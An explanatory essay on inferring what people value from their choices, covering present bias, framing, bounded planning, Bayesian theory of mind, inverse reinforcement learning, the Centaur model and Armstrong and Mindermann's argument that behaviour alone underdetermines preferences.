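*Present bias* is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is happening now. Suppose another episode of a series is worth 6 to a woman and feeling rested tomorrow is worth 10, but anything that isn't immediate counts for half. At noon both are in the future, so she compares 3 with 5 and plans to go to bed at midnight. At midnight the episode is immediate, so she compares 6 with 5 and watches it. Her preference has reversed, although she has learned nothing new.

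Ordinary impatience doesn't have this effect. If she discounted everything by 10% for each hour of delay, both values would grow by the same proportion as midnight approached, so their order would stay the same.

A softmax observer with β = 1 that sees only her choices at night, when she watches 73% of the time, will infer that the episode is worth 1 more to her than rest. At noon, she would say that rest is worth 4 more. Suppose the observer also sees her at noon, when she can set the television to lock itself at midnight and does so 88% of the time. If it pools the two kinds of choice, it will infer that she prefers rest by only 0.3 and hardly cares either way. An assistant with that belief might unlock the television as soon as she asked. Data on her evenings, however plentiful, cannot settle on their own whether the assistant should side with her preference at noon.

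### The same money, described twice

Someone offers a man a choice between £10 for certain and a coin flip for £25 or nothing. The flip is worth £12.50 on average, and he takes it. The next day someone hands him £10, tells him it is his, and offers to let him bet it on a coin flip. If he wins, he gets £15 more, and if he loses, he gives the £10 back. He declines.

*Framing* is the effect that the description of a choice has on what people choose. Suppose a man is offered either £10 for sure or a coin flip that pays £25 or nothing. On another day he is handed £10 and can either keep it or flip a coin to gain £15 or lose the £10. The possible final amounts are the same on both days, but he might flip on the first day and not on the second. *Loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, can explain this difference. If he weighs losses twice as heavily, the flip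 beats the sure £10 by 2.5 on the first day, when nothing looks like a loss. On the second day he measures from the £10 in his hand, so the flip feels worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 20 = −2.5.

A softmax model whose utilities depend only on how much money he ends up with must predict the same choices on both days. But with β = 1, he takes the flip 92% of the time under one description and 8% under the other. If the model is fitted to all his choices together, he will look exactly indifferent. Fitting it only to choices made under the second description will make him look cautious about money, and an AI using that result might leave his savings in cash for decades. His second answer may not be a mistake, since losing £10 may feel worse than never having had it.

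People's attitudes to risk also change with the odds. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) summarises a pattern that psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. People gamble when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and play safe when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. This is why the same person can buy both a lottery ticket and insurance. A model that gives each person a fixed attitude to risk will be wrong in two of these four cases.

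### The free pawn

A beginner at chess takes a pawn, thinking she will lose nothing in return. She hasn't looked far enough ahead, and her opponent captures her queen on the next move. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point and a queen 9, so she ends up 8 points worse off than if she had made a quiet move.

Suppose a chess player takes a pawn, but the move is actually worth −8. An observer who assumes that she plans properly, apart from some softmax noise, can wrongly conclude that she wants to lose. With β = 1, a player who wants to win would choose this move over a quiet one with a probability of about 0.0003, while a player who wants to lose would almost certainly choose it. Even if the observer was 99% sure beforehand that she wanted to win, the observer would now be 97% sure that she wants to lose. If the observer assumes instead that she looks only one move ahead, taking the pawn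 appears to her to gain 1, and a player who wants to win would usually take it. The probability that she wants to lose then falls to 0.4%.

The observer could also keep its assumption of full planning and lower β until the blunder looked plausible. It would then expect her to play badly everywhere, which would be wrong for positions where looking one move ahead is enough.

The number of possible move sequences grows quickly as a person plans further ahead. With 30 possible moves at each turn, there are 900 two-move sequences and 27,000 three-move ones, so a person has to stop somewhere. Lieder and Griffiths report that in one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent. Their choice of what to think about next matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. So people plan quite efficiently on the whole, but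 an assistant that expected them to follow the best strategy at every step would often be wrong.

### Thirteen thousand gambles

Small examples like these can make people look odder than they are. The choices13k dataset is a better guide to how they usually choose between gambles. It contains 13,006 problems, such as choosing between a certain $5 and an even chance of $10, and at least 15 people answered each one five times.

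Liu and colleagues compared people's choices on 9,831 of these problems with the simplest rational rule, which is to take the gamble with the higher average payout. The share of people choosing a gamble had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule's answer. Errors at a constant rate couldn't explain this, because if 60% of people had picked the better gamble on every problem, the correlation would have been perfect. People's errors must therefore depend on the problem, although this could be partly because people err more when two gambles are close in value. The rule's average squared error was 0.258, which is worse than predicting an even split on every problem, since the error from doing that can't exceed 0.25.

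Machine-learning models can still predict these choices well, which suggests that much of the departure from the rule is systematic. If so, fitting β to these choices would treat some of that systematic departure as noise.

### Centaur

In 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues extended this approach well beyond gambles in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*. They introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. They rewrote 160 experiments as plain text, covering over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants, and called the collection Psych-101. It includes slot-machine games, memory tests and gambles. To build Centaur, they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each human response from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. The added parameters amounted to 0.15%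 of the original model's, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues measured how much probability a model gave to the response that the person actually made. They report this as an average negative log-likelihood, which converts into the typical probabilities below. (These are geometric averages and shouldn't be read as the share of correct guesses.)

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive model |
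|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine game with three machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | no model available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared, though its advantage in predicting new people was moderate. The tests on new tasks varied in difficulty. One replaced the spaceships in a story with magic carpets, but the training data, Psych-101, already contained the spaceship version. Another used three slot machines, and Psych-101 already contained games with two machines and with more than three. Logical reasoning was further from the training data, and there Centaur improved on Llama but still gave low probabilities to what people did.

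Some psychologists criticized Centaur, telling O'Grady (2025) in interviews for *Science* that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues ran such tests and found its short-term memory and reaction times quite unlike a person's. These failures matter because a theory of cognition should explain the limits on human memory, among other things. A model that reproduces people's choices without those limits presumably produces them in a different way than people do.

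Other critics doubt that Centaur's predictions reflect much understanding. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that hidden regularities in the training data may contribute to Centaur's success. For instance, if people in some experiment tend to press the same key twice, a model can score well by predicting repeats, whatever the keys stand for. Binz and colleagues had partly anticipated this worry by letting Centaur play without any human responses to continue in three types of experiment. In a two-machine game, it scored 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. That score is harder to achieve by copying a participant's last move, but Centaur had still trained on tasks like these.

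The best argument that Centaur can help explain cognition comes from a case study in which Binz and colleagues used it to improve a simpler model. People chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted correctly but this rule did not, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A model that blended counting ratings with following the more reliable expert fitted the data as well as Centaur did and was easy to understand.

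A single model may soon be able to both predict and explain behaviour. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a method in which a language model writes cognitive models as short programs. These programs matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best handmade models. But even a perfect successor to Centaur would predict the noon plan and the midnight episode equally well, without identifying either as what the woman wants.

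### What language models expect of people

A general-purpose assistant has no special training on psychology experiments, so it has to rely on what it learned about people from text. Liu and colleagues tested this knowledge in 2024 using the choices13k gambles. They described each pair of gambles to five language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, and asked which one a person would choose.

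When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the higher average payout. People's real choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the higher average payout and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. More capable models generally predicted more rational choices, and the smallest Llama's predictions had a correlation of only 0.57 with the higher average payout. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions didn't match either people's choices or the rational rule very closely, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

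The language models did much better at inferring preferences from choices. In an earlier experiment, people had seen 47 decisions, such as someone taking one sweet over two others, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. People's rankings also had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a model that assumes softmax choices and applies Bayes' rule. People seem to interpret each other's choices as more rational than they are, and the language models seem to have learned to do the same.

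This habit is useful when someone chooses in order to be understood, since she will expect onlookers to read her that way, but it is a poor basis for predicting how she will behave at midnight. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict choices in the same gambles, so it is unclear whether the language models were worse at this than people would have been. They cite earlier work in which people also predicted that others would be closer to risk-neutral than they were.

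The models in that study are now more than two years old, and current ones may do better. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of classic economic experiments on several families of language models. On questions of preference, the answers became more human-like as models grew larger or more advanced, while on questions of belief, the advanced large models often gave rational answers. But those experiments tested the models' own choices, and a model could choose as a person would while still predicting that people choose by average payout.

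## Reading a person's goals from their actions

Most of what people do is a series of actions, and the series often reveals more than any single action. If a man opens an office door, looks in, closes it and walks away, he was probably looking for someone who wasn't there. Psychologists call the ability behind this guess *theory of mind*. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) defines it as the human capacity for reasoning about mental states such as beliefs and desires.

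In one account, called *inverse planning*, an observer infers someone's goals and beliefs by asking which ones would make the observed actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this to vision, which reverses computer graphics by working back from an image to a scene. Similarly, the observer reverses planning by working back from actions to goals.

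The inference has four steps:

1. Assume a goal and some beliefs about the surroundings.
2. Work out what a person with that goal and those beliefs would plan to do, allowing for some noise.
3. Calculate how probable the observed actions are under that plan.
4. Repeat this for the other goals and beliefs, then update with Bayes' rule.

### Aliens in a maze

In the simplest version, the person can see everything, so the observer only has to infer the goal, as with the woman walking to the kettle. In the 2009 experiments, each step carries a small penalty until the walker reaches the goal, so a sensible walker takes the shortest route. The softmax choice rule allows for occasional detours.

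The researchers showed 16 people animations of aliens moving through mazes and told them that each alien was heading for one of three marked goals. The animations paused at 99 different points in total, where participants rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall in the way, and others had a wall with a gap. When an alien walked around a wall with a gap, people doubted that it was heading for a goal the gap led to, since it would then have gone through the gap. The same path around a solid wall didn't make that goal seem less likely.

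A model in which the alien has one fixed goal had a correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings. Letting the goal change along the way raised this to 0.97. But a crude rule that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards reached 0.96, so the overall correlations are weak evidence that people do inverse planning. The better evidence comes from clips in which the latest steps fitted two goals equally well but the earlier path favoured one of them. People rated that goal nearly twice as likely as the other, which the crude rule can't explain because it ignores the earlier path.

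The fixed-goal model also fitted best with a β of 0.5, compared with 2 for the model with changing goals. A model that can't represent a change of mind has to treat one as noise. An assistant with the same limitation would mistake a user's change of mind for carelessness.

### The truck behind the building

People often act on false beliefs, so an observer has to infer their beliefs as well as their goals. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied this with a scenario about a hungry student on a campus with three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots. The student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Most observers conclude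 that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there, although that truck never appears.

For a single action A, the joint inference is:

P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

S is the situation, D is what the person desires, and V is what he sees. B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after seeing it. From right to left, the terms are the observer's prior, the chance that the person sees V from where he stands, the chance that he then revises his beliefs from B₀ to B₁, and the chance that someone with those beliefs and desires does A. For a whole walk, the model repeats this at every step.

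Here is a small version with made-up numbers. Suppose the student's favourite lunch is worth 6, his second choice 3, and Lebanese food 0. Walking around the building costs 1 and walking back costs 1. He is 80% confident that the far truck is Mexican, or else 80% confident that it is Lebanese. If he prefers Mexican food and expects to find it, eating Korean food now is worth 3. Going to look is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 − 1 = 4.2, where the 2 is a Korean lunch minus the walk back. With β = 1, he goes to look 77% of the time, and on finding the Lebanese truck he turns back 88% of the time. The probabilities of the whole walk are:

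| Student's favourite | Expects the Mexican truck | Expects the Lebanese truck |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican | 0.77 × 0.88 = 0.68 | 0.23 × 0.88 = 0.20 |
| Korean | 0.12 × 0.99 = 0.12 | 0.12 × 0.99 = 0.12 |

An observer who started with equal priors is now 79% sure that the walker prefers Mexican food and 71% sure that he expected to find it. The two conclusions support each other, because the walk makes most sense if both are true.

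Baker and colleagues showed 16 people 73 scenes of this kind. The full model's correlation with their judgements was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were reached 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student didn't mind how far they walked did nearly as badly, at 0.75 and 0.10. A model based on simple motion cues did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77), though it used ten separately fitted weights, and much worse on desires (0.62). The researchers had dropped five scenes in which no rational student would have walked as shown, so these figures don't show how people interpret baffling behaviour.

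In a second experiment, participants knew which foods the walker preferred but couldn't see where the three food carts were, and had to work out the carts' locations from his route. If he looks at one spot, goes on to another and then comes back to the first, the first spot probably has his second choice. The model's correlation with people's answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the motion cues. This is stronger evidence for the model because it hadn't been built for this task. An assistant could use the same reasoning to learn about its surroundings, for example guessing that the printer is broken when three people in a row walk up to it and leave without paper.

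### What effort reveals

Costs matter in these models because people don't usually go to much trouble for things they hardly want. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that even young children understand others this way. The *naive utility calculus* is the assumption that people choose what gives them the most reward after subtracting the cost:

U(action, outcome) = R(outcome) − C(action)

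A man who crosses the room for a biscuit may like biscuits a little or a lot, but if he cycles across town in the rain for one, he must like them a lot. Refusals work the opposite way. Declining to cross the room suggests he doesn't care for biscuits, but we learn almost nothing if he declines to cycle across town.

In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 80 babies cartoons in which a character jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused to jump a medium one. To reach another target, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. It therefore reached each target equally often, and only the effort differed. Then both targets appeared within easy reach, and the character went to one of them. Babies tend to look longer at things they don't expect, and they looked for an average of 28 seconds when the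 character chose the target it had worked less hard for, compared with 22 seconds when it chose the other.

The barriers also differed in height, so perhaps the babies had only learned that characters go higher for things they like. Further experiments used ramps of different steepness and then gaps of different widths, and the babies' looking times differed in the same direction. The averages across all three experiments were 27 and 22 seconds. Looking times are indirect evidence, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether babies think of the difficulty of an action as felt exertion or as something more like physical force. Still, it is hard to see how a baby who only counted choices could have told the two targets apart.

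Older children's reasoning is easier to study because they can answer questions. In one experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, a puppet took crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, but took cookies when the cookies were closer. Five-year-olds said that he preferred crackers, although he had chosen each snack once. In another experiment, one puppet loved crackers and the other liked both snacks equally. Both took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one who loved crackers, since he had the stronger reason to climb.

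Effort also affects whom children consider nice. Two-year-olds watched one puppet start a musical toy at the first attempt and another succeed only after several. When both refused to help a parent with the toy, the children judged the clumsy puppet nicer, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort.

The naive utility calculus is a theory of how people think others make decisions, which may differ from how others actually make them. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues compare it to our everyday sense of how objects move, which is too simple for a physicist but good enough for catching a ball. They suggest, for example, that when a friend means to help us but plans badly, we may wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about helping. An assistant that copied this intuitive theory would make the same kinds of errors.

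### Turning the idea into an algorithm

*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods in which a program finds a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Its Bayesian version follows the same four steps as inverse planning, with candidate reward functions in place of goals. The 2009 and 2017 studies used these steps to explain human judgements, whereas an engineer wants a reward function that a machine can use. A robot that has inferred that someone wants her coffee hot can look for a way to make it hot in a new kitchen, which it couldn't do by copying her movements.

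The usual algorithm assumes that the person has one reward function throughout and, as in the case of Alice and the bakery, that she knows the true state of the world. Under the second assumption, the student already knows that the far truck is Lebanese, so going to look is pointless whether he prefers Korean or Mexican food. The probability of the whole walk is 0.10 if he prefers Mexican and 0.12 if he prefers Korean, so an observer who starts out 50% sure that he prefers Mexican ends up 47% sure. The walk is then almost worthless as evidence, although human observers inferred a lot from it. An algorithm can infer beliefs as well, but it then has to check many more combinations of beliefs and reward functions. Even with the right assumptions, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well.

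### The gem behind the second door

An observer who assumed competent planning would be misled by the chess beginner who lost her queen. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested how people interpret such failures, using a puzzle in which a character tries to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one animation, the red gem is behind two doors. The character uses a key on the first door without collecting the other keys it needs, then gets stuck at the second.

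As soon as the first door opened, the 18 people included in the analysis recognised that the character wanted the red gem, although they could see that the character could no longer reach it. At the same moment, a softmax observer model that assumed full planning lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, which the character could still reach without a key. Under full planning, a character that wanted the red gem would have fetched the other keys first.

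The human reading makes sense if we assume that the character plans only a few steps ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built this assumption into an algorithm. Their imagined planner searches for a while, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then searches again. Two quantities describe the search:

- The *budget* is the number of positions the planner examines before acting. It is random, and very short and very long searches are both unlikely. With the settings in most of their tests, it averages 38 positions, in a puzzle with about 100,000.
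- The *estimated cost* of a position *s* is f(s) = c(s) + h(s), where c(s) is the cost of getting there and h(s) is a rough guess at the distance left to the goal. The planner examines positions with probability proportional to exp(−f(s) / γ), so it favours those that look close to the goal.

The rough guess about distance ignores locked doors, so a planner whose goal is the red gem will often open the first door to get closer, then run out of budget before its search finds the second. Opening the first door is then good evidence that the red gem is its goal, even though doing so ruins the plan. In the tests, γ was 0.1, which makes a position that looks one unit worse about 22,000 times less likely to be examined next. The planner's mistakes therefore come mostly from stopping too early or relying on a poor guess about distance, and very little from randomness.

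The algorithm keeps a collection of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. Whenever the character moves, the algorithm gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move and less to the others. It extends a plan only when the character reaches the plan's end, and it occasionally brings back a goal it had discarded. Unlike standard inverse reinforcement learning, it doesn't have to solve the whole puzzle for every goal in advance.

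In a pilot study with eight people and ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed, this algorithm's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning reached 0.51, despite the advantage of having access to the paths beforehand. In one path, the character set off with one key and then turned back to fetch another. People inferred that it wanted the gem that needed both keys. The softmax observer still favoured a different gem, because random noise would also produce this kind of backtracking.

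The comparison is less one-sided on accuracy. Three-quarters of the way along a path in the gem puzzle, the limited-planner algorithm ranked the right gem first 74% of the time, after about three seconds of preparation. Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning took 55 minutes to prepare and did no better than guessing, because its calculations hadn't finished. When it was shown the paths beforehand, so that it could focus on the relevant positions, it got 80%. In a small taxi puzzle with only 125 positions, it got 92%, compared with 67% for the limited-planner algorithm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had also generated many of the inefficient paths from their own planner, which favours their algorithm. In a fairer test, using paths from five people, their algorithm found the right goal 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% in a word puzzle.

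People also make other kinds of mistakes. A woman who turns back for her keys one step out of her front door probably slipped, but if she gets as far as the bus stop, she probably forgot to plan for them. Alanqary and colleagues added slips of action and temporary confusion about the goal to the limited planner. Someone with this kind of confusion might stack lettered blocks to spell "paer" when the goal is "pear". People watching an animation of this example named the right word while it was still misspelled.

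A model that allows for so many mistakes could fit almost any behaviour, so its good fit is less convincing. Alanqary and colleagues partly addressed this by removing one kind of mistake at a time. Across all the gem animations, the full model matched people's judgements best, with a correlation of 0.87, though it did slightly worse than simpler models when the only mistakes were slips. But the researchers tuned each model to the same judgements they used to compare the models, and 18 people is a small sample.

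Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that machines shouldn't take people's failure to reach a goal as evidence that they never wanted it. For an assistant, this is probably the right approach most of the time. But the researchers also warn that governments could use mature versions of this technology for surveillance. There the same approach would seem more sinister, because a system that can infer goals from botched plans could also infer that someone intended to commit a crime.

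### Letting a language model suggest the goals

All these programs choose from a short list of goals written by a researcher, such as three gems, five words or, in the largest test, 20 possible attacks on computer servers. A person walking into a kitchen could want many more things than that. CLIPS, a later system from some of the same researchers, also uses the person's spoken instructions as evidence, but someone still has to list the possible goals.

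Language models are good at supplying such lists because their training data includes many descriptions of people in kitchens. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) use a language model to propose hypotheses about what a person wants or believes and to estimate how likely her actions would be under each. An inverse planning model then applies Bayes' rule. On a task based on earlier inverse planning experiments, the combination came close to the ideal answers and beat language models alone, with or without step-by-step reasoning. This held even for small models that usually do badly at theory of mind.

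Inverse planning can't handle thousands of possible goals and actions on its own, so the combined method uses a language model, which can suggest plausible goals for almost any scene. Inverse planning weighs the evidence consistently, which a language model may do badly. Gelpí and colleagues also applied this combined method to open-ended tasks, though they claim only that it has potential there. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) gives language a larger role, using it to construct the model of the rational agent for each situation.

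The combination still depends on the numbers the language model supplies. A model that overrates people's rationality, as GPT-4o did with gambles, might assign almost no probability to someone who wanted the red gem wasting a key on the first door. Bayes' rule would then favour the yellow gem, just as the softmax observer did.

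## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person values

The softmax observer and the limited-planner algorithm reached different conclusions about which gem a character wanted from the same choice of door, because they made different assumptions about how the character plans. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that no amount of observed behaviour would let an observer learn both how people plan and what they want without such assumptions.

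### The argument

Their argument has three premises:

1. A person's behaviour comes from her reward function and her *planner*, which is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her skills, biases and slips.
2. Many different pairs of planner and reward function produce exactly the same behaviour.
3. Choosing the simplest pair doesn't lead to the one we would consider right.

If all three are true, an observer that has only behaviour and a preference for simple explanations to go on can't work out what anyone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so it would learn nothing more by watching her for longer.

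Take a poker player, Alice, who can either call (match her opponent's bet) or fold (give up the hand). She calls when her cards are good and folds when they are bad. At least three explanations fit:

| Alice's planner | Reward for the action she takes | Reward for the other action |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
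| Follows a fixed habit and ignores rewards | 0 | 0 |

Alice could be a perfect optimiser who gets what she wants in every hand of a card game, a perfect anti-optimiser who gets the opposite, or someone who wants nothing at all. All three explanations predict the same play in every hand, but a helper should play as she does if she is an optimiser and do the reverse if she is an anti-optimiser.

Hedging doesn't fully protect a helper that is unsure what a person values. Suppose one action is worth 1 to Alice and the other −1, and the helper has no idea which is which. Its safest policy is to toss a coin, which on average leaves her 1 short of the best result. The worst possible shortfall is 2, from choosing the wrong action. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that generalises this: whatever the helper does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible one under some reward function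 it can't rule out.

They also describe a more believable pair. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if her opponent, Bob, has both remaining tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think he probably doesn't hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his manner that he does hold them. These two reward functions are exact opposites, and her call is sensible under both.

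### How strong the premises are

The first premise is hard to deny because a planner here can be any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The premise therefore doesn't imply that Alice's mind has separate parts for wanting and planning.

The second premise follows from the same freedom. A planner that ignores rewards and always returns Alice's policy fits her behaviour whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial, and the result shouldn't worry us much by itself. Scientists also face endless silly theories that fit their data, and they usually rule them out by preferring simple ones. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise.

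Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits Alice's behaviour is enough to reproduce her policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. But the three pairs in the table are hardly more complex than the policy. The optimiser, for example, needs only the policy plus a few lines that give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does. The pair we would consider right has to include more, such as which of Alice's calls were mistakes and how bad they were. If that took an extra 1,000 bits, a prior that halved with every bit would favour the pairs in the table over the right one by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1.

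This part of the argument has gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in an odd enough language the right pair could be written as a single letter. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which basic operations are short. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the right pair is complex. One of their reasons is that people have looked for a simple way to tell mistakes from wants for a very long time and haven't found one.

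Their result about opposites doesn't need the conjecture. Take the right planner and the right reward function, and reverse the sign of both. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as complex. (Almost is not quite enough, since under a prior that halves with every bit, ten bits amount to odds of about 1,000 to 1. But the programming language determines which of the two is shorter, and that is a strange thing for Alice's wants to depend on.)

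### Three replies

One response is to assume something about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend such premises and call them *normative assumptions*. Assuming that people generally get closer to what they want rules out the anti-optimiser, but not the perfect optimiser, which implies that the chess beginner wanted to lose her queen. We also have to assume something about wants, for example that chess players seldom want to lose. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share assumptions of this kind.

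Watching a person in more settings resolves some ambiguities about what they value, but it helps a lot only once the observer has some assumption about the person's competence. If Alice calls with a winning hand when she can see Bob's cards, she probably wants the money. That inference assumes she is trying to get what she wants, since someone who wanted Bob to win but always acted against their own goals would also call. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about an observer that assumes only that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. To that observer, a person who maximises a reward in every task looks just like one who minimises its negative in every task.

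People can report their own errors, as when a woman who watched television until two says that she meant to go to bed. But this framework treats speech as one more action, so the observer still needs an assumption about when people speak truthfully. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's views of their own rationality are unstable. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a famous puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

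Testimony about mistakes is noisy, but it is still evidence. If people are even slightly more likely to call something a mistake when it is one, an observer who assumes this can learn a lot from many such remarks. The argument therefore shows that some assumption about people must come from outside the data, but it doesn't show that the assumption has to be stronger or more controversial than "people usually try to get what they want".

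### Learning the biases from data

A weak assumption might be enough if a machine could learn the rest. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer that attributes all of this to a weakness for immediate pleasures could conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and a helper with that belief might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

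To avoid guessing which bias is at work, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner itself. They tested it on simulated walkers in mazes where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One walker planned perfectly. Five had biases, such as giving in to nearby temptations or underestimating the chance of slipping. Six more were noisy versions of these. The score is what a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the best possible result:

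| How the observer models the walker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumes softmax choice | 80% |
| Learns the planner from mazes where it knows the rewards | 90% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86% |
| Learns planner and rewards together from scratch | 3% |

Learning did better on average than both fixed assumptions. The last row shows the effect of the ambiguity. When the observer did not initially assume that the walker was competent, it learned almost nothing about the walker's rewards.

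The learned planners were also less accurate than an exact calculation that assumed optimal planning. For the walker that planned perfectly, the best-informed learner scored 87% and the exact calculation scored 98%. The exact calculation also scored 96% or more for four of the five biased walkers without noise, although it fell to 9% for a walker whose only fault was noise. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming perfect planning did well here because an observer only has to identify the best square, and most biased walkers got there eventually. The mazes may therefore make biases look less harmful than they are. The study also included no real people, who probably have different biases in different tasks, which would break the assumption that they always plan in the same way.

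A bias can even help an observer who knows about it to infer what a person values. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a walker near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational walker keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can infer which one that is.

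### When the model is nearly right

Any model of people that an engineer builds will be slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan find that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. This holds for any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any set of observations.

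Suppose a woman can set a heater anywhere from 0 (cold) to 1 (hot). An observer who assumes softmax choice sees her set it to 1 and infers that she likes heat. But people who love the cold might have a compulsion to choose settings very close to 1. If that region is narrow enough, the observer's model can be completely wrong about her even though it is almost exactly right about people in general.

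Hong and colleagues regard such cases as contrived, since the quirk has to sit exactly where the observations fall. Their good news is a bound that holds under stricter conditions:

average of (inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2 / c) × D

D is the gap between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, averaged over the situations she encounters. The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant c is larger when behaviour identifies one reward more clearly. If c = 1 and the average gap is 0.1, the squared error is at most 0.2, and halving the gap halves this limit.

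The bound assumes, roughly, that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward grows, it doesn't become more attractive again as the reward grows further. Ordinary behaviour can violate this assumption. A woman who hardly cares about coffee may go out for a walk, one who likes it moderately may stay in and make some, and one who loves it may go out to a café. Going out is then a sign of caring about coffee either very little or very much. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, so their encouraging result doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

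The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. For example, a person might multiply the value of a reward by 0.9 for each step it is delayed, while the observer assumes 0.98. With five possible actions and a largest reward of 3, the formula that Hong and colleagues derive for short-sighted people shows only that D is at most 1,200. In their maze experiments, the unknown reward lay between 1 and 4, so the squared error could not exceed 9 even without the guarantee.

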